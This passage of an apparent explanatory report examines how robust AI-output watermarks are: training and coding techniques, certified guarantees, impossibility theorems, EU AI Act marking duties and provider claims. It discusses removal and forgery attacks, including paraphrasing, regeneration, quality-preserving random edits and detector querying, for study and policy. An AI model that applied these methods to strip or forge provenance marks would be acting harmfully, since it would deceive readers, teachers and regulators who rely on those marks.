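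Even the definition of "noise" varies across these studies. *Adaptive and Robust Watermark for Generative Tabular Data* (2024) adds noise with a variance of one to every numeric column, whatever its units. Noise of that size would be negligible in a column of salaries but would overwhelm a column of proportions between 0 and 1.

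## What makes a watermark more robust, and can survival be guaranteed?

Designers can make a watermark more robust by training it on noisy examples, strengthening it, adding error-correcting codes, or placing it in the structure or meaning of the content. These methods lower quality, reduce the payload or take more computing time. Researchers can prove that some watermarks survive, but only against very small changes or attackers with limited access to the detector. A theorem shows that, if two disputed assumptions hold, no watermark survives an attacker who may change the content in any way that keeps its quality.

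### Training with noise

HiDDeN, a neural watermark from 2018, became the basis for later ones such as Stable Signature. Like AudioSeal, it jointly trains an encoder that adds the payload and a decoder that reads it, with a noise layer between them that damages each marked picture. Training rewards keeping the marked picture close to the original and reading the bits correctly.

Without the noise layer, the encoder could hide the message in details as fragile as the lowest bits. The noise makes such a message unreadable to the decoder, so the encoder learns to use patterns that survive.

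In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024), Jiang, Guo and colleagues trained HiDDeN with and without Gaussian noise of 0.1. They gave picture quality more weight when training with noise, so the marked pictures from both versions were almost equally close to the originals (SSIM of 0.941 against 0.943). Training with noise still greatly reduced the share of marked pictures for which they could not rule out a missed detection.

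The protection may not extend to damage left out of training. Jiang and colleagues point out that strong attacks designed around the defence still succeed. In the audio results, too, training on one neural codec did not always protect a watermark against another. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) describes another drawback, identity leakage. The changes HiDDeN makes to pictures cluster by user, so they can reveal whose mark a picture carries.

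### Strengthening the mark

According to the averaging formula, doubling a pattern's strength doubles the detector's score and lowers the marked picture's PSNR by 6 dB. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (Beheshti and Xu, 2027) instead applies a very strong mark to a few of the values an image generator starts from.

Their method can watermark any finished picture. It runs the generator backwards to find starting values that correspond to the picture, then sets 317 of the 16,384 values, at secret positions, to 3 or −3. The signs encode the message. Ordinary starting values follow a standard bell curve, and only about 0.3% are above 3 or below −3.

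Large values rarely change sign. Suppose the detector recovers the starting values with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary value then has the wrong sign 25% of the time, while a value set to 3 has the wrong sign only 0.13% of the time. With errors twice as large, the rates rise to 35% and 7%.

The program keeps the picture close to the original by adjusting the starting values over 100 rounds, then mixing in some of the original until the SSIM reaches 0.92. Mixing dilutes the mark, and a stronger mark needs more mixing because it distorts the picture more. This is why Beheshti and Xu found that greater strength did not always help.

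The marked pictures have an average PSNR of 28.8 dB, which means pixels typically change by about nine grey levels. StegaStamp, whose mark visibly blurred photographs, had a similar PSNR of 28.5 dB, but PSNR also falls when a generator redraws details without making the picture worse. Beheshti and Xu show examples where the changes are hard to see, but they did not collect human ratings. Marking one picture takes about 5,000 runs of the generator's denoiser.

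### Codes that repair flipped bits

The simplest error-correcting code repeats every bit and takes a majority vote. If damage flips each copy independently with probability p, a vote among m copies fails with probability

$$P_{\text{error}}=\sum_{k\ge m/2}\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}$$

counting ties as failures. With 16 copies and 30% of them flipped, about 7% of the votes fail. That is a large improvement, but a 256-bit message would then be completely correct only a few times in a billion.

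*Gaussian Shannon* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) therefore combines voting with a low-density parity-check code, which adds check bits that each depend on a few other bits. The decoder uses the failed checks to work out which bits are wrong. The watermark turns 256 message bits into 1,024 coded bits and repeats those 16 times, filling all 16,384 of the generator's starting values. The decoder first tries to repair each copy separately. If no copy passes all its checks, it takes a vote among the copies and tries to repair the result.

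The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 1,000 pictures per experiment and a false positive rate of one in a million. "Ordinary damage" is the average over seven treatments, including noise at 26 dB, blur and strong JPEG compression.

| Watermark | Detected, ordinary damage | Complete message, ordinary damage | Detected, regeneration | Complete message, regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
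| Gaussian Shading | 99.9% | 38.1% | 98% | 8% |
| PRC | 83.4% | 82.7% | 14% | 14% |
| Gaussian Shannon | 100% | 96.5% | 95% | 65% |

Gaussian Shannon recovers the whole message more often than Gaussian Shading but has no advantage in detection, which was already nearly perfect after ordinary damage. After regeneration, its detection rate is slightly lower than Gaussian Shading's, but it recovers eight times as many complete messages. PRC's detection rates are almost the same as its message-recovery rates, which suggests that the test counted a PRC watermark as detected only when the message could be read. That could partly explain why PRC did so much worse here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where detectors found it in about nine out of ten rebuilt pictures.

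The code has almost no effect on picture quality. Gaussian Shannon's FID was 24.42, compared with 24.26 for unmarked pictures. But it uses 64 starting values for every message bit. Complete recovery after ordinary damage fell to 74% with eight copies instead of 16, and to 19% with one. Recovery also fell, to 78%, when the code used fewer copies but six coded bits for each message bit instead of four. Zhang, Huang and Zhang attribute this drop to weaknesses in this type of code at such low rates.

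Beheshti and Xu add a decoding step that uses uncertain votes. They encode a 32-bit user code as 63 bits and repeat each bit five times. Their basic decoder can repair five wrong bits out of 63. If it fails, the program takes the seven bits with the least decisive votes, tries all 128 ways of flipping them, and runs the basic decoder on each result. In the best case, this repairs 12 errors.

For pictures rebuilt by a neural compressor, the extra step raised the share of complete messages from 81.8% to 91.7%, averaged over 1,500 pictures. The step doesn't change the picture, but each additional attempt increases the chance that an unmarked picture will match by accident.

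The full system recovered 94.6% of messages from 500 photographs after a regeneration attack at the gentler setting and 55.4% at the stronger one. The watermark from ZoDiac, which also works on finished pictures, was detected in 18% and 6% of pictures, respectively. The comparison understates the improvement because reading an exact message is harder than detecting a mark.

### Using structure and meaning

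As described earlier, watermarks in the generator's starting noise resist regeneration because they influence shapes and layout, though their detectors can amplify small errors.

Some text watermarks, called semantic watermarks, use meaning in a similar way. They choose each green list from a numerical summary of the preceding text's meaning rather than from its exact words. That summary should stay much the same when someone rewords the text.

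*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) compared two semantic watermarks, SIR and Adaptive, with the original green-list scheme. Adaptive also avoids watermarking predictable words. The attack made many small edits and kept only those that an automatic judge rated as good. Volunteers then compared samples of the successful results with the originals. The table shows averages across seven kinds of edit, from single words to whole documents.

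| Watermark | Removed | Removed, with quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24% | 10% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% |

SIR did worse than the green-list scheme, so basing a watermark on meaning doesn't by itself make it more robust. Because SIR and Adaptive differ in several ways, the test doesn't show which feature made Adaptive stronger. The quality estimates are rough because they rest on at most 20 reviewed texts for each combination of watermark and edit.

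### A guarantee from noisy copies

All these results come from particular attacks, and a better attack might do more damage. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. The detector makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, reads them all and takes a vote. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would give the winning answer, no change shorter than r can reverse the vote:

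$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, r is a distance between pictures, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse bell-curve function from the removal theorem of Zhao and colleagues.

The guarantee works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. A small change to the picture moves the cloud slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. This limits how much any change of that size, even one an attacker chooses carefully, can alter the share of copies on each side of the vote.

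With σ at 0.1 and p at 99%, the radius is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. Spread over the 786,432 values of a 512 × 512 colour picture, that is a change of about a fifteenth of a grey level per value, or about 72 dB. Rounding the values to whole grey levels, as a program does when it saves an edited picture, typically changes the picture about four times as much.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to a 30-bit version of HiDDeN on 128-by-128-pixel images. Their best variant measures the bit accuracy of each noisy copy and uses the median as the detector's score. If p is the share of copies that reach the detection threshold, the same formula gives the radius within which the median must stay at or above that threshold.

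They used noise of 0.1 and 10,000 copies, at 99.9% confidence. Even if the decoder reads every copy perfectly, 10,000 copies can show only that p is above about 99.93%. The largest radius they could certify was therefore about 0.32, equivalent to about 57 dB for pictures of that size.

More noise doesn't always increase the radius. A larger σ increases it directly, but also makes the copies harder to read, which lowers p. This is why noise training and smoothing work well together. The drawback is that the detector has to decode thousands of copies of every picture it checks.

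The guarantee covers very few of the changes a picture might undergo. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves the larger example picture by about 44, or 190 times the radius of 0.23. Many watermarks survive that much random noise, but the guarantee doesn't extend that far because it would have to hold for every change of that length, including the worst one. Rotating or cropping a picture also changes most of its pixel values far too much for the guarantee to apply.

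Any guarantee for a post-hoc watermark must stop short of the unmarked original, because the detector is supposed to reject that image. With a 40 dB watermark in the larger picture, the distance from the marked image to the original is 8.9. Certifying nearly all of that distance with p at 99% would require noise of about 3.8, nearly four times the range from black to white.

Smoothing can still help against damage beyond the certified radius. Jiang and colleagues compressed marked pictures increasingly heavily with JPEG, down to quality 20 out of 100. Ordinary HiDDeN eventually missed the watermark in 25% of them, while the smoothed version missed almost none. They used only 100 noisy copies per picture in this test.

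### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a watermark can be strong, meaning that it survives every change that preserves the content's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words.

Their attacker doesn't need the key or even the name of the watermarking scheme. The proof assumes two things:

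- The attacker can judge whether a new version answers the original request as well as the marked version did.
- The attacker can make random changes that often keep the quality. Repeating them must lead, within a reasonable number of steps, to a nearly random choice from all the good answers.

The attacker repeatedly changes the content and rejects any version that is worse than the marked one. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting point. A detector with a low false positive rate flags only a small share of all good answers, so it will almost certainly not flag the result. If both assumptions hold, this attack works against any watermark in any kind of content.

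The new version doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. A student who wants to hand in a generated essay, for example, can just as well use another that would get the same grade. This makes the theorem much broader than the one by Zhao and colleagues, which gives a useful limit only when the watermark has changed the picture very little. But this broader theorem is less relevant to someone who needs to preserve a particular photograph or statement.

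In tests on text from Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, the attack reduced the average z-scores of three watermarks from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. The researchers asked GPT-4 to compare the attacked texts with the marked ones on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the marked text) to 1. Its average scores were between −0.09 and −0.07, a slight preference for the marked text.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves a related result without a random walk. A watermark can't have all four properties: its detector accepts marked pictures, the detector rejects unmarked ones, nobody without the key can tell the two apart, and the mark survives every change that keeps quality. If nobody can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, replacing a marked picture with an unmarked one keeps the quality. The detector would then have to accept the replacement because the mark survives every such change,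 but also reject it because it is unmarked.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the two assumptions. To see whether edited texts still depended on their starting points, they took two answers to the same request and edited one up to 1,000 times. Language models then correctly identified which answer the edited text came from in all 4,555 tests, although 53 of the tests required stronger models than the one used first.

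This shows that the walk had not reached a random choice among all good answers, but a watermark can disappear long before that. If one news article is about a flood and the other about an election, the topic alone is enough to identify the source, even when the watermark is gone. In the same study, sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed the SIR watermark from 75% of texts, although the models could still identify their sources.

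The theorem also requires that small edits connect enough of the good answers without passing through bad ones, and nobody has shown that they do. A text halfway between two good stories, for example, might be so muddled that any competent judge would reject it.

The judge was the more serious obstacle. The best one Harel-Canada and colleagues tested scored 77% against human judgements on F1, a measure that combines missed and false identifications. Errors accumulate over many edits. The attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average, but only about 10% when adjusted for the volunteers' judgements of quality.

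In these experiments, the attack was unreliable with models from 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, and Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved. The experiments also covered only text, so they don't show how difficult the attack would be for pictures or sound.

### Why the guarantee and the theorem are compatible

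A smoothing certificate covers only changes near one picture, while the impossibility theorem allows the attacker to end up with a completely different one. Two unrelated pictures whose values vary as in the earlier example are about 250 apart, roughly a thousand times the certificate's radius of 0.23. A detector can therefore be guaranteed to recognise everything within that radius even though equally good unmarked pictures exist far outside it.

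A certified watermark is weak in the theorem's sense. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues don't expect weak watermarks to stop a determined attacker, but they think these watermarks can still be useful, for example to keep generated content out of training data, to trace exact copies, or to make it more expensive or inconvenient to generate misinformation or cheat on assignments.

### How many symbols can change?

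Coding theory measures a change by how many of the watermark's symbols it alters. If each symbol has q possible values, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove that no scheme can withstand every independent corruption of more than this share of them:

$$\alpha^*=1-\frac{1}{q}$$

For bits, q is 2 and the limit is one half. The proof replaces every symbol with one drawn at random. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so the replacement changes about 1 − 1/q of the symbols. The result is a random string, so a detector that still reported a watermark would also have to report one in random strings that never had a watermark.

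Allowing more false alarms doesn't get around this limit. Beyond it, a detector that flags half of all random strings can find at most about half of the marked ones, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Below the limit, a watermark can be detected if it is long enough. Suppose a detector knows all 16,384 expected bits. If random damage flips 45% of them, the number of matches is still about 13 standard deviations above chance. If it flips 49%, the number is about 2.6 standard deviations above chance, and reaching a threshold of 4.75 would take about 56,000 bits. Reading a message is harder than detecting a watermark. By the standard theory of noisy channels, no code can reliably recover a 256-bit message from 16,384 bits if more than about 43% of them flip at random.

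The limit applies to the watermark's symbols, not to the visible content. Francati and colleagues found that slightly cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half the signs in the PRC watermark. The picture looked intact, but the decoder consistently failed. The crop may only have moved the signs out of position, as rotation does with a pixel pattern. If so, a detector that first reversed the crop might still find the watermark.

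Removing a watermark from text usually requires more visible change. If a detector splits words equally into green and red, replacing a word at random changes its colour only half the time. An attacker who replaces words at random must therefore replace every word to reach the 50% limit, unless the green lists also depend on neighbouring words.

### Codes that look random

Error-correcting codes can make a watermark easier for outsiders to notice, because repeated or related bits form regular patterns. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs codes that avoid this problem. No efficient program can distinguish the coded bits from random ones without the key, even after seeing many examples. A decoder that has the key can correct a fixed share of errors, however long the text is.

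A program can watermark a generative model's output by replacing the random numbers the model uses with coded bits. If the code is secure, nobody without the key can find a difference in quality between marked and unmarked output. Christ and Gunn used this method to build the first undetectable text watermark that tolerates a constant rate of random substitutions and deletions. Its security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

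Insertions and deletions need special treatment because they shift all the words that follow. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) extends the method to insertions. Each symbol in the text points to a position in an underlying code, so the detector can still use a symbol that has moved.

Undetectability doesn't make a watermark impossible to remove. The PRC watermark for images is designed to be undetectable, but in the comparison above it survived ordinary damage less often than Gaussian Shading. But Gaussian Shading can lose its undetectability in practice. Lee and Chang explain that some deployments reuse random values to speed up detection, which lets someone with many marked pictures recognise the pattern.

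### Security against people who can query the detector

According to *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), a watermark that must survive attackers with access to its detector needs a code that stays robust against attackers with access to its decoder. Lee and Chang prove a guarantee of this kind for their image watermark. Even if attackers can submit a batch of queries to the detector, the change they make to an image is not appreciably better at removing the watermark than random noise √2 times as large.

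The factor √2 arises because the watermark splits the generator's starting values into two equal parts. A permanent secret transformation protects one part, and a new transformation for every picture protects the other. The proof allows for an attacker who can tell the two parts apart but can't learn the useful directions within either. Such an attacker can put the whole change into one part. The change is then √2 times as strong there as it would be if spread over both, but within that part it works no better than random noise.

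The guarantee covers only how attackers compare with random noise, not how much noise the watermark survives. Lee and Chang measured that separately on 100 pictures. They changed the starting values by a distance of 30, where the full set of values typically has a length of 128. Random noise and an attack designed for this type of watermark each removed the simple mark from 8% of the pictures. For a 512-bit message, the rates were 17% for noise and 19% for the attack, a difference that chance could easily explain.

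The proof applies to changes measured in the starting values, not in the visible picture, so it doesn't cover attackers who exploit how small pixel changes are amplified. It also doesn't cover regeneration, although the watermark survived regeneration at all three strengths that Lee and Chang tested.

The guarantee also assumes that attackers choose all their queries in advance. Attackers who adapt each query to the previous answers might learn the transformation used for one picture and use it to uncover the permanent one. Lee and Chang suggest that services limit queries per account and watch for suspicious sequences, which would slow such an attack but not rule it out. They think security against adaptive attackers would probably require a design with no permanent transformation, and they leave that problem open.

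## What do deployed watermarks promise, and what does the law require?

European Union law requires AI providers to mark their output and to make the marks as robust as available technology and reasonable cost allow. An official code of practice lists noise among the changes a mark must survive, but gives no noise level or minimum detection rate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI expect their watermarks to survive ordinary handling, but none of them claims that the marks will withstand a determined attempt to remove them.

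### The duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That grace period has ended, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

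Some content that is hard to mark falls outside the duty. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) excludes source code, single words and image captions. Synthetic tables are not on the list of covered content either, although a table meant for people to read might count as text.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission describes signing as voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by August, according to Anthropic. That number may include organisations that only use AI systems, because the Code has a separate section for them. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate in July. Signatories can therefore use it to show that they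 comply, but signing isn't conclusive proof. The Act still binds providers that haven't signed.

### What a mark must withstand

The Commission's guidelines define robustness as the ability to identify AI content under varying conditions, "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks", so robustness includes resistance to deliberate removal.

The Code is stricter about common alterations than about attacks. Signatories must ensure their marks are robust to "typical processing operations". The table sorts the Code's main examples by type of content.

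| Kind of change | Pictures and video | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes values in place | Noise added or removed, filtering, recompression, screenshots | Noise added or removed, filtering, recompression, voice enhancement | Swapped words, lookalike characters |
| Moves the content | Mirroring, cropping, scaling, rotation | Pitch shifting, time stretching | Inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing, translation cycles |
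| Leaves digital form and returns | Printing and scanning, filming a screen | Playing and re-recording | Printing and scanning, then character recognition |

Signatories must ensure that robustness "is assessed" against malicious behaviour, such as removal, regeneration or copying a mark onto other content. They choose which threats are plausible, and the Code doesn't define a failing result. But the same measure opens with a general commitment to maintain performance under alterations and attacks as far as feasible, so a regulator could still object to a mark that fails too easily.

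Including paraphrasing in typical processing is ambitious because, by the earlier estimate, most SynthID-Text passages go undetected after a general language model rewrites them. Typical processing is also hard to distinguish from an attack for pictures. Noise removal is listed as typical and regeneration as malicious, but the same denoiser can clean up a grainy photograph or complete a noise-and-restore attack.

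The Code requires signatories to report error rates, but lets them use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two providers could both report that their marks survive noise after testing different noise levels at different false positive rates. The same damaged image can pass at one false positive rate and fail at another, as in the 32-bit example at the start.

### How much "technically feasible" allows

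Under Article 50(2), marks must be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under the guidelines, a solution is feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology, and providers don't have to use a method that is still undeveloped or not yet on the market.

Feasibility doesn't depend on a provider's resources, so a small company can't claim that a mark is infeasible just because it lacks engineers. Cost can be considered separately. For example, a navigation system built into a car may use only metadata, which is less robust, if its output can't leave the vehicle.

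The state of the art means accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research. A watermark such as CRAW, which survived neural audio codecs in its inventors' tests, would probably not set the legal standard because of those tests alone. But providers must keep updating their marks as good practice changes.

*Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University analysis, concludes that the law requires proportionate effort and was written with the limits of watermarking in mind. A requirement that watermarks survive every attack might be impossible to meet, given the theorem by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues.

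### What the providers claim

Anthropic said in August 2026 that lightly editing text that carries Claude's watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, "probably won't remove the watermark completely", but that replacing every word will.

Most editing falls between those two cases. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark may be undetectable in text that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed with other writing. The machine-learning researcher Raschka also expects moderate to severe editing to remove it. This fits the earlier calculations for random word replacement.

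For images, Google aims to make attacks by outsiders infeasible at scale. Gowal and colleagues don't claim to stop an attacker who has the model. White-box tests by Gesny and Giboulot suggest why. With full knowledge of the detector, they removed two other neural watermarks by making changes far too faint to see. Because Google's aim covers only attacks at scale, it also doesn't rule out that someone could remove the watermark from a single picture by working on it for a long time.

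Google uses its SynthID watermark for most of its generated text, images, audio and video, according to Information Age. OpenAI announced SynthID for its images in May and extended it to audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In October, OpenAI said it was expanding its provenance work to text in the EU. It had reportedly built a text watermark earlier but held it back because people might circumvent it.

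The public can use only some detectors. OpenAI lets anyone check images, audio files and PDFs, but doesn't list plain text as a supported type. Anyone can check a file for Anthropic's signed metadata, but Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and other eligible organisations, and for businesses that must check their own Claude output.

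The Code allows this restriction for free-form text, where less reliable detectors could mislead the public. The restriction must end once better detectors become standard. For other content that may reach the general public, signatories must make detection available to everyone.

### Removal tools

People began advertising watermark removal tools within days of Anthropic's first notice, which Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) covered on 12 August. The next day, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) summarised a BleepingComputer investigation, which found that almost none of the tools could be shown to work. Anthropic had not yet released a detector, so nobody outside the company could test the claims.

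Many of the tools strip metadata or hidden characters, which has no effect on Claude's text mark because the mark consists of the choice of words. Removing it takes substantial rewriting, and at least one developer admitted that their tool's function for this didn't work yet. SC Media also warned of a supply-chain risk, since people were installing unverified software from unfamiliar sources.

These reports describe the market in its first few days. They show that sellers lacked evidence for their claims, but they don't show that removal is difficult. A tool that thoroughly reworded a text would probably weaken the mark, as paraphrasing did in the experiments.

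### What a missing mark proves

A missing mark doesn't show that a person made the content. It may come from a model that adds no watermark or whose watermark uses a different key. A text may also be too short for detection, or someone may have rewritten it. For this reason, OpenAI's checker reports no firm conclusion when it finds nothing.

The strength of a negative result as evidence depends on what happened to the content before the test. Suppose a watermarked model wrote half the essays in a large pile and people wrote the other half. If nobody has edited the essays, and the detector finds 98% of the marked ones at a 1% false positive rate, an essay with no detected mark has only about a 2% chance of being machine-written. Now suppose another model has reworded every machine-written essay, so the detector finds only 12% of them. The chance is then 47%, barely below the 50% before the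 test.

A detected mark indicates that an AI system probably processed the content, not that the system supplied the ideas. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. The Commission's guidelines list AI translation among the exempt forms of editing, so the mark can appear on text that the law doesn't require anyone to mark.

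### Why providers combine several records

Signed metadata can hold more information than a watermark, such as which program made a picture and how someone edited it, but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI gives this as its reason for using both.

The Code requires both layers for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text is the easiest type of content to rewrite, but it needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Plain text of 200 tokens or fewer needs neither layer.

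A provider can also store a fingerprint, a compact description of the content that a program can look up later. Because a fingerprint describes the visible or audible content, it may still match after regeneration has erased the watermark, if the result is close enough to the original. The provider has to keep a record of what it generated, which raises questions of privacy and cost. Under the Code, fingerprints are optional and aren't sufficient on their own.

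For text, the provider can instead log its output and compare a questioned passage with the log. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists logging as one of five approaches, alongside watermarks, metadata, marks in the text's structure, and detection from writing style or other traces.

These combinations help most against accidental loss. Deliberately regenerating a picture usually produces a new file without the original metadata, and may also erase the watermark. Signatories may not sell or promote tools meant to circumvent marks, but that commitment doesn't bind other companies.

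### The dispute over mandatory text marks

The software engineer Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that even a fairly weak language model that doesn't watermark its output can remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text. The paraphrasing results mostly support this, though long texts sometimes keep a detectable trace.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a system that substantially paraphrases text must mark its own output. Rewriting Claude's text with another compliant model should therefore replace one mark with another, but people can still avoid this by using a model that adds no mark.

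Anthropic responds to the problem of complete rewrites by arguing that the resulting text may no longer count as AI-generated. This argument is reasonable when a person does the rewriting, but much weaker when a second model does it, because a machine still chose every word.

The better defence of watermarking is that many people will copy text without trying to hide where it came from. The deletion tests described earlier suggest that a mark can survive much ordinary editing. A person is also unlikely to reproduce a keyed pattern by accident, as Goedecke accepts. Watermarks also appear to do little harm to the text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject the claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

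Forgery is a more serious objection, because a forged mark could lead a teacher or employer to accuse an honest writer. UNU cites research from ETH Zurich, presented in 2024, in which attackers queried watermarked models and learned enough to remove their marks or forge them on human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for less than $50 in queries. The work predates Claude's watermark, so it doesn't show that Claude's mark is equally vulnerable.

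Goedecke also objects to public detectors, because someone can keep changing a text until the detector stops finding the mark. The Code allows signatories to restrict access to detectors for plain text and encourages them to limit the number of queries, both of which make this harder. It also requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which they can do by passing queries between services without publishing their keys.

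The Commission's longer-term goal is harder to reconcile with robustness. Its guidelines call for standard detectors that anyone can build into their own software, ideally running on a personal device. Checking documents on the device would protect users' privacy. But unless the design keeps the secret needed for removal out of the software, attackers could query the detector without limit and might also gain the white-box access that makes small, targeted changes effective.
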